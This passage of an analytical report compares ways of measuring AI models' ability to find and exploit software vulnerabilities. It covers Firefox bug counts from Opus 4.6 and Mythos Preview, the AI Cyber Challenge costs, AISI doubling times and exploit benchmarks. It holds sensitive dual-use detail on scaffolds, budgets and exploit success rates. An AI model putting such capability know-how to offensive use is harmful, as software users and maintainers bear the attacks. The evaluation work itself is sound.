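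Opus 4.6 had no custom scaffold, and the human work came after the search. Anthropic's result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself, while the contest better shows what a system can deliver unattended. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a scaffold built around one class of bug can make a system look stronger while narrowing what it can find. Some of that system's ability then comes from the engineers who built the scaffold.

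The two arrangements also scale differently. Suppose a scaffold takes 2,000 hours to build and checking a finding by hand takes four hours. After 500 findings, checking has taken as long as building the scaffold, and each new finding adds four more hours. Anthropic reached this point in the spring of 2026, when it named people's capacity to triage, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck.

### What each kind of checking catches

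Scoring against planted flaws is the only one of the methods that shows what a system missed. It also makes false claims easy to catch, since an input either triggers the flaw or doesn't. But the result depends on details of the test. One planted flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input, so systems that tried the input once discarded valid proofs. The organisers reran each input 100 times by default. Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, triggered a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it. In both cases, systems found a real flaw but failed to recognise it, an error that nobody would notice in a search of ordinary software.

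The organisers also had to decide what counts as one flaw. In shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool, they planted the same overflow at five places in a single function and counted five flaws, although some systems recognised the pattern and fixed them all together. A maintainer might well have called it one bug. Counting CVE records doesn't resolve the problem either, as at least four of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two each.

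Google and Anthropic both had their own experts review findings, which catches things that a crash test can't, such as a crash that only a developer could cause. But the reviewers work for the company that will announce the total, and none of the companies said how many findings its reviewers had rejected. The reviewers also know less than the maintainers about how people use the software, which matters in disputes like the one over OpenSC.

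Outside firms are more independent, although the finder still pays them. The Mythos Preview results show their value. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, rejected or downgraded 38% of the findings the model had rated high or critical. However, the firms also confirm bugs that somebody has already reported or that no attacker can reach, which Anthropic's definition of a true positive allows.

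Maintainers can usually answer these questions, so their acceptance is the strongest evidence that a flaw matters. Firefox's maintainers accepted 22 of 112 reports as vulnerabilities, and curl's accepted five of 45. But maintainers have reasons to play down flaws in their own code, and an overworked volunteer who never replies looks the same in the statistics as one who disagrees. A merged patch, such as the one in OpenSC, also doesn't always show that maintainers considered the flaw a vulnerability.

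### The preference for memory corruption

All of these checks are easier for memory corruption, so Carlini and colleagues concentrated on it in February. The same preference affects the other counts. Zhang and colleagues list the contest's real flaws by the alarm each set off, such as a heap overflow, an integer overflow or running out of memory, so a flaw that set off no alarm was unlikely to be listed.

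Anthropic's later programme had no such limit, but its findings are still mostly memory corruption. Of the 95 public CVE records on the November dashboard, 65 (68%) are for reading or writing outside a buffer or using memory after its release. Seven of the 16 CVEs in OpenAI's March list are memory errors, and most of the others are logic flaws such as missing permission checks.

Aardvark's small count therefore covers a wider range of flaws than Anthropic's large one, and confirming each flaw probably took more human judgement. Searching old C code is a good way to get a high number of validated findings. That work is useful, but one could infer little from the total about flaws in a web shop's login page.

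### Better units

Pesoli and colleagues propose replacing headline totals with 16 figures, including the numbers of candidates, submitted reports and accepted findings, the hours spent on checking, and the cost of runs that found nothing. Each of the three companies had published at most a handful of these figures when it made its announcement. The AI Cyber Challenge comes closest to providing all 16.

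Precision is the share of submitted reports that the recipient accepts. Opus 4.6's precision at Firefox was 20% (22 of 112), so Mozilla had to read about five reports for each vulnerability. Some of the other 90 may have been real bugs without security consequences. Leaving out duplicates, the AI Cyber Challenge systems together reached 84% for proofs of vulnerability and 49% for patches, but an automatic test judged those submissions, and it is much easier to satisfy than Mozilla's security team. Nobody outside the companies can calculate precision for Big Sleep's 20 findings, Aardvark's ten or the 500 from Opus 4.6 announced in February.

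Another is the cost per accepted vulnerability:

cost per accepted vulnerability = (search + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' time) ÷ vulnerabilities accepted

Pesoli and colleagues show how easily people misjudge the cost of finding a flaw. Anthropic had reported that one run of Mythos Preview found an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD for under $50. But nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48, the search cost at most about $420 to $830 per finding, before anyone had checked them. For Firefox, assuming half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, so it could easily cost more than searching.

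Only the contest published enough to try this unit, and then only for the search. The seven systems found 54 planted and 18 real flaws for $359,000, or about $5,000 each. The cost per accepted proof gives a very different ranking from the official one:

| Team | Official rank | Cost per point | Cost per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | $263 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | $181 | $1,410 |
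| Theori | 3 | $151 | $940 |
| FuzzingBrain | 4 | $491 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | 5 | $425 | $2,060 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | $379 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | 7 | $813 | $7,800 |

Trail of Bits (2025) called its cost of $181 per point remarkably efficient, but Theori's was lower. Team Atlanta ranks fifth in cost per accepted proof, partly because this measure ignores patches and bundles, which together earned it most of its lead. The last flaws in a program also cost more to find than the first, so a low cost per flaw can simply mean that a team stopped early.

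Anthropic regards patched flaws as a more reliable measure than true positives. A patch is public and maintainers decide whether to accept it, so the finder can't easily inflate the number. But the counts on the days of the announcements mostly reflect how long ago maintainers had received the reports. Google had no patched flaws, Anthropic had at least three, the AI Cyber Challenge contestants had written 11 patches for real flaws, and OpenAI gave no figure. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) also distinguishes releasing a patch from installing it, and a patch protects only the users who have installed it.

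*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that organisations should not judge AI security tools only by the number of flaws they find, because a tool that multiplies findings can overload the people who fix them. It suggests measuring, among other things, how much sooner users are safe. By this standard, Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw was an excellent result, because the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Aardvark's scanning of new commits would also do well. The maintainer of CGIF heard about its flaw a month after Anthropic found it. For most of the other flaws, nobody has published the dates needed to calculate this measure.

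The age of flaws and the rediscovery of known flaws are popular but poor measures for comparing these efforts. Anthropic stressed that some of the flaws it found had gone undetected for decades, but Pesoli and colleagues note that a flaw's age doesn't show how hard it was to find or how much harm it could do. An old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach. They also warn against treating the rediscovery of known flaws as a measure of discovery, since anyone who prepares such a test has already narrowed the search. The test on which Aardvark scored 92% included an undisclosed share of known flaws.

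The most direct measure would be how many attacks a search prevents. Mosk compared organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that did not. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the first group's disclosed flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. But the number of exploited flaws stayed about the same while disclosures more than doubled, which by itself would cut the share by more than half. It is good news that the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks, but the finding doesn't show that there were fewer attacks.

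None of the four headline counts is large enough for this kind of study. More than 40,000 CVEs appeared in 2024, so even 500 more would add little over 1%. The closest thing to a test case is the SQLite flaw that Google says attackers were preparing to use in July 2025, but nobody can tell whether they would have succeeded.

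## How fast the ability grew, measured on repeated tests

The four headline counts are a poor measure of how much the models improved, because the searches behind them differed in many ways. Giving successive models the same task removes most of these differences. If an old model and a new one search the same code with the same tools and budget, and success is defined the same way, the model is the main remaining explanation for a change in the result. DARPA's contest didn't keep the task the same, since the organisers changed both the software and the rules between the semifinal and the final.

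Repeated tests have weaknesses too. The answers may have been in a model's training data, and once models solve nearly every task in a test, its scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

### Opus 4.6 on Firefox

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that in late 2025 Anthropic's researchers noticed Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws. They built a harder test from past Firefox vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them. Since the model might have read about those flaws in training, the researchers then asked it to find unreported flaws in Firefox.

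Anthropic's researchers started with the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from the websites a user visits and can be studied on its own. Within twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it again, and they filed a report with a patch that Claude had written. By then, Claude had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each finding. Mozilla could handle unvalidated reports because they came with minimal test cases that let its security team reproduce each problem quickly, according to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*.

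The two-week search in January 2026 led to 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, seven moderate and one low (The Hacker News, 2026). The other 90 or so concerned crashes and logic errors that did not affect security (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts all 112 as true positives, a much looser standard than Mozilla's.

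Mozilla can give a flaw a high rating even if no one has shown that an attack is possible. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company generally doesn't build exploits to test a flaw. If normal browsing can trigger the flaw and a sanitizer reports a use-after-free or an access outside a buffer, Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs more than one such flaw to take over the browser.

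### From 22 to 271

On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. That is 12.3 times the 22 from Opus 4.6, and the mix of severities barely changed:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main release with the fixes | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
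| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Rated moderate | 7 | 80 |
| Rated low | 1 | 11 |
| CVEs | 22 | 3, shared with 45 other bugs |

Mozilla rated both batches, so more generous ratings by the finder can't explain the rise. But much else about the search had changed. For the later batch, Mozilla had built its own system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. The system started many temporary virtual machines in parallel and assigned each one a file to search. It also removed duplicates and fed the findings into Mozilla's normal process for fixing security bugs. Firefox engineers helped tune the system and choose where to search.

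The kind of flaw had also changed. Mozilla looked especially for sandbox escapes, which let an attacker who already controls a web page's process break into the rest of the browser. The agent could modify the sandboxed part of Firefox to simulate such an attacker. Mozilla doesn't report how long the search ran or what it cost, so readers can't calculate how many flaws each model found per dollar.

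Counting CVEs would reverse the result. Mozilla gives each outside report its own CVE, so the 22 flaws from Anthropic got 22. At the time, it grouped internally found bugs under shared CVEs, so the 271 shared three with 45 others. By that count, the stronger model found about a seventh as many flaws. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report that Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds, and warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

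Mythos Preview had a harder task because many of the easier flaws were probably gone. Mozilla had already fixed the 22 flaws, and its own engineers had found dozens more after seeing Anthropic's method, according to Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

Mozilla's figures for April allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The company fixed 423 security bugs that month, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Mozilla says roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models using the same system, and a third from other techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 bugs, roughly eight times the 37 or so that the other models found. Both groups used the same tools, but Mozilla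 may have run Mythos Preview far more, and fixes for some of the bugs the other models found had gone into earlier releases.

The April search also missed many flaws. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote at the time that the browser's defects are finite and that developers would soon be able to find them all. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, to selected customers. It found 81 more Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). That is nearly half the number of high-severity flaws that Mythos Preview had found, though some of the 81 may be in code written since April.

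### CyberGym and the 7,000 entry points

CyberGym, the benchmark that Opus 4.5 had almost solved, tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, usually by producing an input that triggers the flaw. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's success rate on CyberGym doubled in four months, a result Anthropic published in early February 2026. The rate must have been 50% or less at the start of that period, and it can't double again now that the benchmark is almost solved. A benchmark like CyberGym is therefore useful only for a short time, while models go from failing most tasks to solving most of them.

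By April 2026, Mythos Preview had mostly reached the top of the benchmarks Anthropic relied on, so Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days, which a model cannot simply remember from its training data. But zero-day counts, like the headline counts, depend heavily on the size of the search.

In an internal test, Anthropic runs each model once at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. It grades the worst crash the model can produce on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced between 150 and 175 crashes in the lowest tier and about 100 in the next, or roughly 250 to 275 across the two. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the same two tiers, a little over twice as many.

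This test is better evidence than the Firefox numbers of how much the model's ability to find flaws improved, because the code, the number of runs and the grading stayed the same. It suggests that a large part of the twelvefold rise at Firefox came from searching more, or from searching in better places. But the test may understate the improvement, because each entry point counts only once, however many flaws a model finds there, and with a single run the model can't benefit from repeated attempts. Two crashes could also have the same cause.

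The gap was much wider at the top of the scale. Opus 4.6 produced one crash in the third tier and none above it, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

### Writing exploits

Models improved at writing exploits much faster than at finding flaws. After the Firefox search, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to break into a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of Firefox's defences removed, including the sandbox. To succeed, it had to read and write files on the test computer. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in about 350 tries, which cost about $4,000. Ben Asher and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and none succeeded.

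Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits when Anthropic reran the experiment. If it also had about 350 tries, it succeeded slightly more than half the time.

Two academic benchmarks from 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, show a similar jump. Both start from known, patched flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). ExploitGym has 898 flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench has 41, all from Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench team checked its results.

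| Test | What stayed the same | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in OSS-Fuzz projects, two lowest tiers | One run at each of about 7,000 entry points | 250–275 | 595 |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws, two hours each, defences off | 15 | 157 |
| Exploits for the Firefox flaws | The flaws and the stripped-down engine | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the engine | 41 flaws, 300 turns per attempt | 0 | 21 |

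Later models have scored higher. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded at 15 tasks (1.7%) and Mythos Preview at 157 (17.5%). Bot Mutiny gives scores of 32.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, although OpenAI may have used different time limits and defences. OpenAI also ran another test on two of its models, using the same research harness for both. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws in Linux, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948.

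The same two Claude models differ by a factor of two on one test and 90 on another. One likely reason is that an exploit requires many steps in a row, and a single failure can ruin it. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete all ten in about 0.6% of its tries. At 94% per step, it will complete them in 54% of its tries. Making each step about 1.6 times as reliable therefore produces about 90 times as many finished exploits. Finding a crash usually takes fewer steps, so the same improvement has a smaller effect there, and neither ratio alone shows how much the model improved overall.

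### Doubling times

The most useful independent measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

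In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from data on general software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit research group.

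Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't tell by how much, because its test has too few long tasks to measure models this capable. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has to limit models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text they read and write) per task to get a usable estimate. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

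AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against company networks, where versions of a model with the same name can perform differently. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one network in three of ten attempts, while the first version had never finished it.

In AISI's earlier tests, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Apprentice-level tasks are suited to someone with one to three years of security experience.

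About six months passed between Google's announcement of 20 flaws and Anthropic's of more than 500. In that time, the number of flaws announced grew 25-fold, while at AISI's two rates the tasks that the best models could complete would have become 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. These measures are different, and a modest increase in the length of tasks a model can complete could greatly increase the number of flaws it finds if many had been just out of reach. Big Sleep may also have used a model that was no longer the best available in August 2025. Even so, before Mythos Preview, AISI had measured nothing close to a 25-fold rise in six months.

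The fastest published doubling time is the least informative. It comes from SCONE-bench, a test from Anthropic and its research partners in which models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. The updated version uses 12 real thefts reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of all the models. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount stolen by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that pace it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, but the 12 contracts hold a limited amount of money. The total also depends heavily on the few contracts that hold the most. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract.

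According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6. It came out in June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. In 2025, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones.

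### The model, the scaffold and the budget

The strongest evidence that the model matters most comes from ExploitBench. When every model ran in the same harness, Mythos Preview took full control of Chrome's engine for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any. The only other successes on the leaderboard were two by a model in a proprietary scaffold, so the scaffold helped, but much less than a better model did.

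Anthropic's open-source searches support this too, since the company says it used the same simple scaffold for Mythos Preview as in its earlier searches. It gives Claude Code a one-paragraph prompt that is essentially a request to find a vulnerability in the program. Claude first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting flaws, and separate agents then search different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent checks whether each report is real and important. Any competent programmer could copy this setup, so it is unlikely to be Anthropic's main advantage.

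Mozilla credits its progress in finding bugs both to stronger models and to much better ways of using them. In earlier years it tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. It later built a system that could also write and run test cases. Using that system with Opus 4.6, it found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities before it had access to Mythos Preview. Google's Naptime had already shown in 2024 that models do better when they can run code.

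Results also depend on how much is spent. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview several hundred times on FFmpeg for roughly $10,000 and found several flaws, but a single run might have found none of them. In its network tests, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on its short tasks, and still expects that a larger budget would improve the results. An attempt of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable model. A team could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far in each.

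AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between model and budget. Suppose an old model finds 10 flaws on a small budget and 20 on a large one, while a new model finds 25 and 100. Upgrading both the model and the budget multiplies the count by ten. If the model changes first, it accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the budget for a factor of 4. If the budget changes first, it accounts for a factor of 2 and the model for a factor of 5. An organisation that upgrades both at once, as Mozilla did, can't measure the two effects separately.

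Older models do quite well when someone shows them where to look. ExploitBench gives each model the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw, and all the models tested could trigger the flaws. The newer ones did better only at turning a flaw into an attack. In Anthropic's test at 7,000 entry points, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 produced about as many low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6. A scaffold might therefore get similar results from a weak model by showing it one small piece of code at a time.

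That plan would produce many false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a flaw. A weak model that spots 90% of the flaws but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless functions would produce 18 real findings and 499 false ones. A better model that spots as many flaws but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless functions would produce about 10 false ones. A sanitizer can filter out most false alarms about memory corruption, so using the weak model there mainly takes extra computing time. The better model would save people a lot of checking when the reports concern logic flaws.

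Different teams have also found the same flaws, as Calif and Wiz did in PHP. Anthropic shares credit for its OpenSSL finding with Aisle, a security company with its own AI system. These cases suggest that finding at least some serious flaws doesn't depend on one particular model or scaffold. They don't show how much each team's model contributed, or how many other flaws only one team could have found.

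Most of the direct comparisons are between Opus 4.6 and later models, but Google, DARPA and OpenAI announced their bug counts before Opus 4.6 came out. For the months in between, the main evidence from models tested on the same tasks is AISI's trend, the doubling on CyberGym and the Firefox exploits, where Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Opus 4.5 not at all. To measure the improvement directly, someone would have to run GPT-5 or a 2025 version of Gemini on the projects that Claude searched in February, with the same tools and budget. Only Anthropic could set up that test, because it never published the list of projects.
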